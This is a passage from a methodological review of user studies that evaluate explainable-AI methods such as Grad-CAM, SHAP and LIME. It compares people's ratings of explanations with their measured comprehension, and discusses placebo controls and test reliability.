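*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reports an even clearer failure in an experiment with text. The researchers gave reviews random positive or negative labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model learned to sort the reviews with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Some people use a model's attention scores as attributions, but the articles received just 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words, so no reader could have found the rule by looking for the highest scores.

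*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal spurious signals that the user doesn't know about. It proposes a way to score the methods themselves. A good score would show that a method's explanations contain the information, but people might still overlook it, especially if they have no sound model to compare with.

Part of the problem in the 2020 study does seem to lie with the users. Adebayo and colleagues separately checked a network trained to tell birds from dogs and confirmed that the maps emphasized the planted background. Most testers noticed that something was off in the maps they saw but hesitated to reject the model. Some may have thought that using the background was acceptable as long as the predictions were right. A rating of whether to sell the model combines what people noticed with how much they minded it,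 so it helps to ask about the two separately, as the researchers partly did by collecting testers' reasons.

A planted signal must also be hard to find without the explanation. *Two4Two* (2021) provides software that generates artificial images with known biases. In a first study, 30 people looked at a grid of these images sorted only by the model's output and tried to work out which patterns the model used. Later studies can use their answers as a baseline for judging whether an explanation adds anything.

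### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In other studies, people judge whether a prediction is right. This is harder to tell from an attribution, because a wrong prediction can have a correct explanation.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of visual explanation. Two were heatmaps, including Grad-CAM, and two matched parts of the image to parts of training images. The researchers used bird species that most people can't identify and hid the predicted class names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

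In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and chose the correct one. The researchers give 40% as an example of participants' accuracy, compared with 25% by guessing. They treat the second task as their main one because the first doesn't measure whether explanations help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Seeing four explanations at once also makes it harder to accept the first plausible one.

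Participants still wanted explanations. They said they would switch to a model without them only if it was between 6.2% and 10.9% more accurate.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found that heatmaps helped people no more than the most similar training images did. People shown heatmaps were worse at telling dog breeds apart than the AI alone. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heatmaps, because people who know little about dog breeds may overrule a good classifier whatever explanation they see. The researchers also found that automatic scores of heatmap quality were a poor guide to how well people performed with the heatmaps.

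In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) asked 139 people to judge whether a network's individual predictions were correct. For each hidden prediction, participants saw the photograph, its true label and one explanation. Half of the predictions were correct. The study included five kinds of heatmap, as well as confidence scores, which show how strongly the network favoured its top three classes.

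| Explanation | Correct predictions that people judged correct | Wrong predictions that people judged wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 75.2% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 78.4% | 42.1% | 60.3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 74.8% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| SHAP | 33.5% | 78.1% | 55.8% |
| LIME | 59.0% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.1% | 50.4% | 53.2% |

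Simple confidence scores helped more than any heatmap. The choice of heatmap affected how often participants judged a prediction to be correct more than how well they could tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Participants judged 68% of all predictions to be correct with Grad-CAM, but only 28% with SHAP. Labarta and colleagues conclude that SHAP was the best method for getting people to question a decision. But someone who judged every prediction to be wrong would score 100% on the measure behind that conclusion without understanding anything.

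The task can also penalize people who do understand. The researchers describe a classifier that recognized a horse only because of a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. A participant who noticed this in the heatmap could reasonably expect the prediction to be wrong, but would get no credit because the prediction happened to be right.

### Choosing a classifier and locating its errors

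In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people without AI expertise to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. The classifiers' true accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%, but on the images in the test they all gave the same answers and differed only in their attribution maps. Each participant worked with one kind of map, made five choices, and rated their understanding of the explanations from 1 to 7.

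| Map | Correct choices at the start | Average self-rated understanding at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 4.0 |
| SHAP | 47% | 3.9 |
| LIME | 36% | 4.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 21% | 3.7 |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The ratings hardly varied, although accuracy ranged from below chance to nearly 80%. LIME got the highest rating, but its users scored close to chance. Each method had only 15 participants, so the small differences in ratings mean little, but the differences in accuracy are large.

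Participants then spent about 15 minutes talking to one of two chatbots or reading the explanations on their own, and took the same test again. Averaged over the four kinds of map, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points with a chatbot that the researchers had trained to discuss explanations, 8 points with an ordinary chatbot, and 2 points with reading alone. In this case, self-rated understanding moved in the same direction as accuracy. It rose by 1.3 points with the trained chatbot and 0.8 points with the ordinary one, but did not rise with reading alone.

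The test worked only because the researchers chose images for which the better classifiers had more sensible maps. They say they did this to test whether people can use an explanation when it contains useful information. On other images, a poor classifier may have a more sensible map than an accurate one. A high score therefore shows that people can recognize a sensible map, but not that they could use maps to choose a classifier in practice.

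Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people to locate a model's systematic errors. The model predicted hourly bike rentals from features such as temperature and wind speed. The researchers had trained it on too little data, so it had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. Participants saw plots of how much each value of a feature contributed to the prediction. The model is explainable by design, so the plots show how it actually works.

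Participants practised with feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and made predictions for new cases. They then answered eight questions about how the model behaves and eight about where it goes wrong. For the second set, the right answer was the range of values in which the model differed most from a model trained on all the data.

Participants correctly answered about 48% of the questions about the model's behaviour and 33% of those about its errors, compared with 20% and 17% by guessing. Even so, their own predictions were more accurate than the model's, with an average error of 99 rentals compared with 121.

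Kruschel and colleagues caution that better predictions don't prove that people understood the model. Someone who knows that few people cycle in strong wind can correct a forecast of high demand on a windy day without looking at a plot. Every participant saw the plots, so the study can't show how much the plots helped. Whether people could consult a chatbot or a fixed list of questions and answers made no significant difference.

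### The pattern across 68 studies

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. The review covers only people's performance, not their ratings. Maps sometimes improved performance, but studies often found no effect, and some found that maps made performance worse.

Müller separates tasks that focus on the AI, such as predicting its output or detecting its biases, from tasks that focus on the image, such as classifying it with the AI's help. Maps helped less often in image-focused tasks, and usually only when the AI was right. In AI-focused tasks, they usually helped only when the AI was wrong.

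A likely reason is that people already expect an AI to be right, so they learn something new about it from a map mainly when the map reveals a failure. When people classify the image themselves, a map can direct them to the relevant part if the AI's prediction is correct, but may mislead them if it is wrong.

This pattern means a study's result depends partly on how many wrong predictions it includes. Suppose a map improves people's judgements by 10 percentage points when the AI is wrong and has no effect when it is right. In a test where half the predictions are wrong, the average improvement is 5 points. In everyday use of an AI that is right 95% of the time, it is half a point.

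The attribution method had surprisingly little influence on results overall, although individual studies such as the classifier-choice experiment found large differences. Results depended heavily on what researchers compared the maps with. Müller set no minimum quality standard for the studies, so the review is better evidence of how much results vary than of the size of any effect.

### From the test to a real decision

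People who do well when a researcher asks them to study an explanation may ignore it when making a decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two situations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They used a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain percentage. It explained its answer with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized, rather than with an attribution map.

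In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They got 64% right with either kind of explanation. They would have done better by giving the true answer every time, which would have scored 75%, because the researchers had told them the true fat content and the AI was right 75% of the time. Most participants preferred the photographs and trusted the AI more with them.

In the second experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves. They were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations. This time most people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with lists.

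The prediction task had therefore given no sign that photographs would be better at exposing the AI's errors, and the ratings from the decision task favored the wrong kind of explanation. Self-rated understanding did not differ between the two kinds. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They compared only two kinds of explanation in one setting, so their results show that a prediction task can mislead but don't establish how often this happens.

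They suggest that the difference comes from mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but they can judge a meal while barely glancing at the explanation. This could also apply to heatmaps and SHAP charts, although the study didn't test them.

A smaller follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people made the same decisions about meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that having to talk made participants pay more attention to the explanations.

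## Empty explanations as a check on both measures

People may rate an explanation highly because it looks helpful, or pass a test because they could have answered the questions without it. To check for this, researchers can give some participants an explanation that contains no information about the model. If ratings or scores reflect what people learn from explanations, they should be lower in this group than among people who get the real explanation.

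The idea comes from a 1978 social psychology experiment in which Langer, Blank and Chanowitz asked 120 people at a library copier to let someone go first. When the person had only a few copies to make, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the person said they had to make copies, which added no information to the request. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) brought this comparison into explainable AI with *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*.

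### No explanation, a placebo or a random map

Researchers commonly compare an explanation with no explanation, according to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024). This comparison shows whether people do better with an explanation than with examples and prior knowledge alone, but not whether the explanation's content made the difference. People who see a chart may also spend longer on the task, take it more seriously, or give higher ratings because someone seems to have made an effort.

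A placebo explanation keeps these side effects but removes the information. If participants already know what the credit model takes into account, a placebo for Ana could be the sentence "Your score depends on your income and your missed payments." If participants do better with the real chart than with this sentence, the reason can't be merely that they had something to read, though it could still be the chart format.

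A randomised chart or map deals with that problem because it looks like a real attribution. Ana's might show −12 for income and +3 for missed payments. But it can also mislead, because a reader who believes it will think Ana's income counted against her. If people with real charts outscore people with random ones, the real charts may have raised scores or the random ones may have lowered them. Researchers need a group without charts to tell which.

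In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) distinguish random or false explanations from placebos and consider them generally unsuitable as a baseline. That seems too strict for heatmaps, because it is hard to colour part of a picture without implying that the model used that part. Baer and colleagues used false explanations as a graded control by lowering the correctness of their heatmaps in steps.

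### Placebo sentences in three experiments

Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan a diet for their mother. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebo explanations and ten saw real ones. All the explanations were sentences, not feature attributions. One placebo read, "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real version said that the algorithm used the details to calculate calorie and nutritional needs.

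Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with eight in the placebo group and six in the real-explanation group. Eiband and colleagues conclude that placebos may produce similar levels of trust to real explanations. However, ratings did differ somewhat with the content of the explanations. Six people with real explanations strongly agreed that these had made the algorithm more understandable, compared with two people with placebos. Ten people per group is too few to establish either the similarity or the difference.

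The placebos may also have affected which meals people chose. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. One placebo wasn't quite empty, though, because it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The study had no comprehension test, so it is a check only on ratings.

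Shymanski and colleagues checked both measures by asking 189 people, divided equally into three groups, to choose the best ages at which to start drawing Social Security, the US public pension. An online calculator supplied the right answers. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the correct ages afterwards. One group got nothing more, one got placebo explanations, and one got "actionable" explanations, which gave usable reasons. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebo said that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits. The actionable explanation said that people with long lifespans should file later to increase their monthly payments. The researchers wrote these texts themselves, so this study didn't test feature attributions either.

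Participants then worked through ten new cases without explanations. Their choices were off by an average of 2.52 years in the group that had received actionable explanations, 3.05 in the placebo group and 2.87 in the group that had received none. The placebo and no-explanation groups were statistically equivalent to within half a year, which is good evidence that the placebos were empty.

The table compares the actionable group with the placebo group. Every difference favours the actionable explanations. The effect size for test error is estimated from the reported averages and test statistic.

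| Measure | Difference in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | about 0.6 | .003 |
| Rated explanatory power | 0.30 | .09 |
| Satisfaction with the practice section | 0.23 | .45 |
| Satisfaction with the AI agent | 0.04 | .84 |

Shymanski and colleagues conclude that users found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying, but they demonstrated equivalence only for satisfaction with the agent, measured with statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent." The explanatory power ratings are closer to perceived understanding, since they include whether the explanations helped people understand the scenarios. These ratings were higher for the useful explanations, but the difference was about half as large as the difference in test scores. With 63 people per group, a true difference of that size would reach significance only about 40% of the time. The test was clearly the more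 sensitive measure, but the study doesn't show that people can't feel the difference between an empty explanation and a useful one.

The evidence that the actionable explanations were better than none is weaker. The difference in test error was not significant (p = .07), but the difference in bonus payments was (p = .04). The bonus for an answer fell to zero at an error of four years, so an answer that was off by four years earned the same as one that was off by eight.

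People who made smaller errors also gave higher ratings for the practice section (r = −.39) and for explanatory power (r = −.32). The software had shown them their errors throughout the test before they gave these ratings, so the correlations don't show that they could sense their own understanding.

The same researchers had run a similar experiment with chess puzzles, which Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) describe in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. Participants given a placebo read that the recommended move was the most advantageous, while those given an actionable explanation read the name of the tactic, such as a fork. Again, the actionable group did better on the test, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The evidence is weaker because the scores combined speed and accuracy, and the researchers discarded 163 of 371 test attempts, including any with more than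 ten mistakes.

People were not significantly more satisfied with placebos than with no explanation in either the Social Security experiment or the chess experiment. The library experiment's result therefore doesn't carry over reliably to explanations of AI.

### Random bars for a price model

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used a placebo alongside actual feature attributions. They showed 796 crowd workers pairs of models that predicted Airbnb listing prices. For each pair, workers saw both models' predictions and errors for one listing, and a bar chart of feature importance for each model. They then chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings.

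One group of workers saw SHAP values, two saw the weights of simple linear models (ridge or lasso regression), and a fourth saw bars of random length. The models used either 19 or 27 features, and most of the eight extra features were categories such as room type.

| Bars | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
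| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With the larger set, workers with SHAP scored 9 percentage points higher than workers with random bars. Their lead over the 50% expected from guessing was larger, almost 20 points, because workers with random bars also beat 50%. Workers with ridge weights did 13.5 points worse than workers with random bars. Dinu and colleagues conclude that the attributions were of marginal use and sometimes led to worse decisions.

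They suspect that workers with random bars picked the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned against this. Doing so would have given the right answer for five of the ten listings with 19 features and six of the ten with the larger set, which closely matches the results. Comparing the results with 50% would have attributed to the explanations what people could learn from the displayed errors.

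Some of the questions were also nearly impossible, because the two models differed too little for any chart to reasonably be expected to reveal it. With 19 features, the better ridge model had an accuracy score of 0.448 on new listings and the worse one 0.440, and the lasso models were about as close. The gap was widest for the models that SHAP explained with the larger set, at 0.648 against 0.286, so SHAP may have done best there partly because its questions were easier. Because everyone saw some kind of chart, the study can't show whether people did worse with ridge weights than they would have with no chart.

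### When ratings react and performance does not

Ratings sometimes fall when explanations are empty, even though performance stays the same. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had three professional fraud analysts review online purchases, with 500 transactions in each condition. The analysts saw a model's risk score, either alone or with a list of six features. Depending on the condition, the features came from LIME, SHAP or a similar method, were random, or were plainly irrelevant, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

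With random or irrelevant features, the analysts were less confident than with real attributions and rated the quality of the information lower than with no explanation. Their decisions hardly changed. Wrong decisions cost 8.9% of the possible revenue with the score alone, 9.7% to 11.6% with real attributions, 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant benefit from any explanation.

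In this case, only the ratings distinguished the empty explanations from the real ones. The analysts may have had little use for any explanation, since they already knew how to recognize fraud. They also saw the random and irrelevant lists last, and may have learned to ignore explanations by then.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a smaller drop in ratings from an experiment in which 1,058 people guessed the ages of people in photographs. One group saw an AI's guess with a heatmap from the same model. A second group saw the same guess with a heatmap from a model trained to rely on the background, and a third saw it with random patches around the edge of the photograph. In that order, the groups rated the maps 5.37, 5.05 and 4.71 out of 7 for being understandable and reasonable. Their own guesses were off by 8.0, 8.5 and 8.7 years, and these differences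 were not significant. Guessing an age isn't a comprehension test, however, because people can adopt the AI's guess without looking at the map.

A fall in ratings shows only that people noticed something odd. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations were less meaningful to humans. But an odd-looking map can be correct. If a model recognizes dogs by the background, a correct map will highlight the background, and people may rate it lower than a false map that highlights the dog. A placebo should therefore look plausible enough that people can't reject it at a glance.

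Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, applied a placebo control to written accounts of SHAP values, using language models in place of human readers. The accounts didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks. The models' confidence rose, which the researchers attribute to the presence of text rather than its content. A language model's stated confidence is poor evidence of how people feel, so this result needs repeating with people.

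### Tests that cannot react

If users score the same on a comprehension test with real and empty explanations, the real ones may be useless, or the test may be too easy or too hard to show a benefit.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* used a control map, made without the model, that showed whatever stands out to the eye in a photograph. In the bias experiment, a classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background. The researchers balanced right and wrong classifications, as Hase and Bansal had, to keep participants from relying on their own knowledge of the animals. After three rounds of training, participants predicted the classifier's answers correctly 62.9% of the time without maps, 61.4% with the control map, and 84.1% with Grad-CAM, so the test clearly distinguishes an informative map from an empty one.

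The same procedure failed to do so with two species of fox. People without maps got 58.8% right in the last round, people with the control map 48.5%, and people with real maps between 54.1% and 62.6%. None of the real methods was significantly better than no map. The researchers suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image a classifier uses but not what it detects there, which matters when two animals look alike. But perhaps nobody could have learned this classifier's behaviour from 15 photographs.

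Researchers could check that a test's questions can be answered by adding a positive control, a group given help that ought to work. The structured attention graph served as one in the counterfactual test by Shitole and colleagues. Students who used it did well, so the near-chance scores with heatmaps were not caused by impossible questions.

The invented results below show how the controls work together. Participants rate their understanding of the credit model from 1 to 7 and then predict 20 decisions, of which a guesser would get 10 right. The positive control group gets the model's formula.

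| Situation | Measure | No chart | Placebo | Real chart | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real understanding | Rating | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| | Score | 11 | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| Mere reassurance | Rating | 3.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| | Score | 11 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| Test too easy | Rating | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| | Score | 18 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Test too hard | Rating | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
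| | Score | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The real chart raises the rating from 3.0 to 5.2 in all four situations, so a study with only a rating and a no-chart group couldn't tell them apart. The placebo group's rating shows when the chart is mainly reassuring people, because it then rises almost as much. The formula group's scores show whether the test could have detected an improvement. When people score 18 without a chart, they can probably answer the items from common knowledge, such as that lenders dislike missed payments. When even people with the formula score 11, the task itself may be the problem, for instance because each applicant is on the screen for only two seconds.

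## Ratings and test scores from the same participants

Researchers need ratings and test scores from the same people to find out whether a rating can replace a test. Baer and colleagues collected both from 200 participants and controlled how correct the explanations were, so they could check whether ratings predict test scores better for some explanations than for others.

### Four levels of correctness

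Participants saw curves of 200 points. Each curve was a random wiggle with one added peak or valley that took up 15% of the curve's length. The simulated classifier put curves with an added peak in one class and curves with an added valley in the other. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap highlighted its location, but participants had to work out for themselves which feature there determined the class.

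For one group, the highlighting covered the added peak or valley. For the other three, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

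| Correctness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of .50. The two lowest groups did significantly worse than the group with fully correct heatmaps, and nobody in those two groups got more than 15 of the 20 curves right. The comparison between the 85% and 100% groups was inconclusive.

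Ratings fell as well. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. Baer and colleagues describe this decline as more gradual than the decline in accuracy. If opinions follow a bell curve, the drop from 59% to 37% is a little under 0.6 standard deviations, compared with almost 0.9 for accuracy. So the ratings varied with the quality of the explanations, but only about two thirds as much as the test scores did.

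The level of the ratings is more misleading than their trend. In the lowest group, about 18 of 48 people agreed that they understood the AI, but only two could name the pattern it used, and 33 named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve. A researcher who tested only these heatmaps could have reported from the ratings that more than a third of users understood the AI, although accuracy was barely above chance.

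Baer and colleagues also examined whether participants who gave higher ratings predicted better. Averaged over the four groups, the five ratings correlated strongly with each other (.65 to .83) but weakly with accuracy (.24 at most). In the group with fully correct heatmaps, the correlations with accuracy ranged from .28 to .43. In the other groups, most were near zero, though the correlation for helpfulness ratings was .25 in the 85% group and .22 in the 55% group. The researchers conclude that ratings correlated with accuracy only when explanations were fully correct, and even then mainly among people who predicted well.

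### How noise limits a correlation

The correlations may be weak for a simpler reason. If everyone in a group is guessing, their scores differ only by luck, and even honest, perceptive ratings can't correlate with luck. Twenty guesses with a 50% chance each produce a standard deviation of .112, only slightly smaller than the .131 and .125 in the two lowest groups.

Kuder-Richardson formula 21 (KR-21) turns this comparison into an estimate of reliability. For a test with k right-or-wrong questions, an average accuracy p and a standard deviation s,

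reliability = k/(k − 1) × [1 − p(1 − p)/(k × s²)]

The term p(1 − p)/k is the variance that luck alone would produce if everyone had the same chance p of answering each question correctly. The formula compares this with s², the observed variance. With fully correct heatmaps, luck would produce a variance of .690 × .310 / 20, or .0107, while the observed variance was .237², or .0562. The reliability is therefore 20/19 × (1 − .0107/.0562), which is about .85.

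Reliability in turn limits how strongly a test can correlate with anything else:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the test)

The table applies both formulas to the published averages and standard deviations. Baer and colleagues don't report these figures. The third column shows the correlation with accuracy that a perfect, noise-free rating would have. The last column starts from .35, which is near the middle of the correlations in the 100% group. It shows what noise in the test would reduce that correlation to in the other groups if the true correlation were the same in every group. Noise in the ratings doesn't affect this comparison as long as it is equal in all groups.

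| Correctness | Reliability of the test | Correlation for a perfect rating | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .85 | .92 | .35 |
| 85% | .67 | .82 | .31 |
| 70% | .29 | .54 | .20 |
| 55% | .21 | .46 | .17 |

In the two lowest groups, the test scores had so little reliable variation that noise alone would reduce their correlation with the ratings to .20 or less. With about 50 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with true values from about −.28 to .28, so these results don't show that the ratings had stopped measuring understanding.

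Noise is a much weaker explanation for the low correlations in the 85% group. The test was still fairly reliable, so we would expect a correlation of about .31, but most were near zero. People in this group also differed less in real skill than people with fully correct heatmaps. If a given difference in skill changes the ratings by the same amount in both groups, the expected correlation falls to about .22. The rest of the gap could be a real effect of incorrect explanations or chance. A correlation of .35 in one group of 51 people and zero in another do not quite differ significantly (p is about .07).

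KR-21 assumes that all questions are equally hard and underestimates reliability when they aren't. The questions here probably differ in difficulty, because the random part of a curve can partly hide the added peak or valley, so the estimates are likely somewhat low.

The claim about people who predicted well has weaker support. It comes from splitting the 100% group into the 23 people who got at least 16 curves right and the 28 who didn't. Correlations were between .21 and .33 among the 23 and between −.15 and .10 among the 28. With 23 people, even a correlation of .33 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.10 to .65. Splitting a group by its scores also removes much of the variation in scores that a correlation depends on. Baer and colleagues advise caution about this analysis.

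Even in the best result, ratings predict test scores only modestly. If ratings and scores both follow bell curves and correlate at .35, someone whose rating is above the median has about a 61% chance of also scoring above the median, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

### Disagreement between people and between explanations

Researchers who compare ratings with test scores may want to know whether people who feel they understand actually do, or whether the best-rated explanation teaches the most. These two questions can have different answers. Suppose a lender tries out a plain chart and an animated chart, with three readers per chart, and each reader rates their understanding from 1 to 7 and then predicts 20 decisions.

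| Invented case | Plain chart, ratings | Plain chart, scores | Animated chart, ratings | Animated chart, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5 | 12, 14, 16 | 5, 6, 7 | 9, 11, 13 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 12, 9, 12 | 5, 6, 7 | 16, 13, 16 |

In case A, readers know how they compare with other readers of the same chart, since a higher rating always goes with a higher score. But the lender would choose the wrong chart by relying on the ratings, because the animation raised everyone's rating without helping anyone. In case B, the lender would choose the right chart but couldn't use the ratings to tell which readers of that chart need more help.

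A single correlation over all six readers hides both patterns. It is −.06 in case A, where ratings and scores agree perfectly within each chart, and .63 in case B, where they are unrelated within each chart. It therefore matters that Baer's team reported the correlations for each group separately.

Noise also affects the two comparisons differently. Averaging over 50 people cancels out most of the luck in individual scores, so a test too short to rank individuals can still show which of two explanations works better, as the accuracies in the heatmap study did. The same applies to ratings.

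### Ratings that agree mostly with other ratings

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied a larger sample of 286 people. Participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered 14 multiple-choice questions about them, such as what someone would probably prefer. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five. Seven groups saw different kinds of explanation, including relevance scores for features of the description, and an eighth saw none. Participants then filled in a 30-item questionnaire about how explainable the agent was.

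Participants' explainability ratings correlated at .15 with their number of correct answers, at .43 with how socially competent the agent seemed, and at .56 with their trust in it. The correlation with correct answers is statistically significant, with a confidence interval from about .03 to .26, but ratings account for roughly 2% of the variation in scores, compared with about 31% of the variation in trust.

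Part of that difference comes from the method. Trust and explainability were both questionnaire scores from the same person on the same afternoon, so the person's mood would shift both ratings in the same direction. Mood doesn't affect a count of correct answers in this way.

The score also doesn't measure how well people understood the agent. The questions required common sense about human preferences, and participants could answer them without looking at the explanation. There was no model to understand, since Silva and colleagues had written the explanations by hand. They had also told participants that a different agent answered each question, so participants had little reason to work out how any one agent reasoned. The low correlation therefore shows that explainability ratings are a poor guide to how well people perform with an agent's help, but it doesn't show how the ratings relate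 to comprehension.

On the questionnaire, the group that saw no explanations gave an average of 158 points out of 210, or 5.3 on the 7-point scale, although many of the statements were about how clear and useful the explanations were. Some people in this group may have treated the suggestions themselves as explanations. People who saw the agent's probability for each answer gave an average of 145. The highest average was 177, from people who saw explanations of what would have to change for the second most likely answer to be right. A score well above the midpoint of 120 is therefore not evidence that an explanation helped anyone understand.

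Ratings differed significantly between kinds of explanation, but participants' accuracy did not. This mismatch is separate from the weak relationship between people's ratings and their scores. Hase and Bansal compared ratings with accuracy for individual explanations rather than kinds of explanation, and their results were inconclusive.

### Three maps with the same satisfaction

Kares and colleagues found differences between the explanations in test scores but not in ratings. They showed graduates in information and communication technology one of three kinds of map for an image classifier: Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation traces the output back to the pixels, keeping only positive signals, and tends to produce something like a drawing of the object's edges.

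For each of 12 image classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of that class the network classified correctly. They then judged whether the network would classify each of six more photographs correctly. At the end, they completed the eight-item Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The analysis included 166 people.

| Map | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Average error of the estimates | Wrong judgements about photographs |
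|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.98 | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.91 | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 3.87 | 21.3 points | 40% |

The estimates were significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other maps. On individual photographs, Grad-CAM significantly outperformed only LIME. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the maps. Kares and colleagues conclude that the ratings revealed little about how useful a map is for understanding the classifier.

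But the three maps rank in the same order on satisfaction as on both tests. The results differ in whether the gaps between the maps are significant. Calculated from the reported confidence intervals, Grad-CAM's advantage over LIME is about 0.6 standard deviations for the estimates and 0.2 for satisfaction. The interval for satisfaction runs from about 0.2 in LIME's favour to almost 0.6 in Grad-CAM's. The ratings may have missed a real difference because they are less sensitive, or satisfaction may not have differed. Trust in the maps followed a different order, with LIME slightly ahead.

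The tests also have a problem, because participants might have scored higher by ignoring the maps and answering "correct" every time. The network was a standard ResNet-50, which classifies about 76% of the photographs in the full validation set correctly. Kares and colleagues don't report how many of the test photographs it classified correctly. If the proportion was similar, a participant who always answered "correct" would have been wrong on about 24% of them, compared with 37% to 40% in the three groups.

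Small differences in optimism could even produce the observed ranking. Suppose the network was right about 76% of the photographs and people answered at random. Those who said "correct" 75% of the time would be wrong on 37% of the photographs, and those who said it 69% of the time would be wrong on 40%. These figures match the results for Grad-CAM and LIME. This is a realistic possibility because Labarta and colleagues found that the choice of map changes how often people judge a prediction to be correct.

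Giving the same percentage estimate every time might also have worked well. Someone who always said 76% would be off by 18 points on average only if the network's accuracy differed widely between classes, for instance if it was 58% on half of them and 94% on the other half. Participants didn't know the 76% figure, but if a good default guess is as accurate as the estimates people make with maps, better estimates with one kind of map may reflect a better default guess rather than a better understanding of the classifier.

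Grad-CAM had another advantage because the researchers displayed its map over the clearly visible photograph, while LIME's map left the photograph only faintly visible and guided backpropagation's left it out. They put the original photograph above every map to reduce this difference, but people in the other two groups still had to combine the two pictures in their heads.

### Charts that people can explore

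Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, found a partial disagreement of the same kind. They built a linear model that sorted university applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, using fifteen attributes such as test scores. Each of 199 participants used one of four interfaces to learn how the model worked.

The interfaces varied in two ways. "White-box" versions included a bar chart, much like Ana's, that showed how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. "Black-box" versions showed only the applicant's attributes and the decision. Interactive versions let people change an applicant's attributes and see whether the decision changed, while static versions offered a fixed set of applicants to browse.

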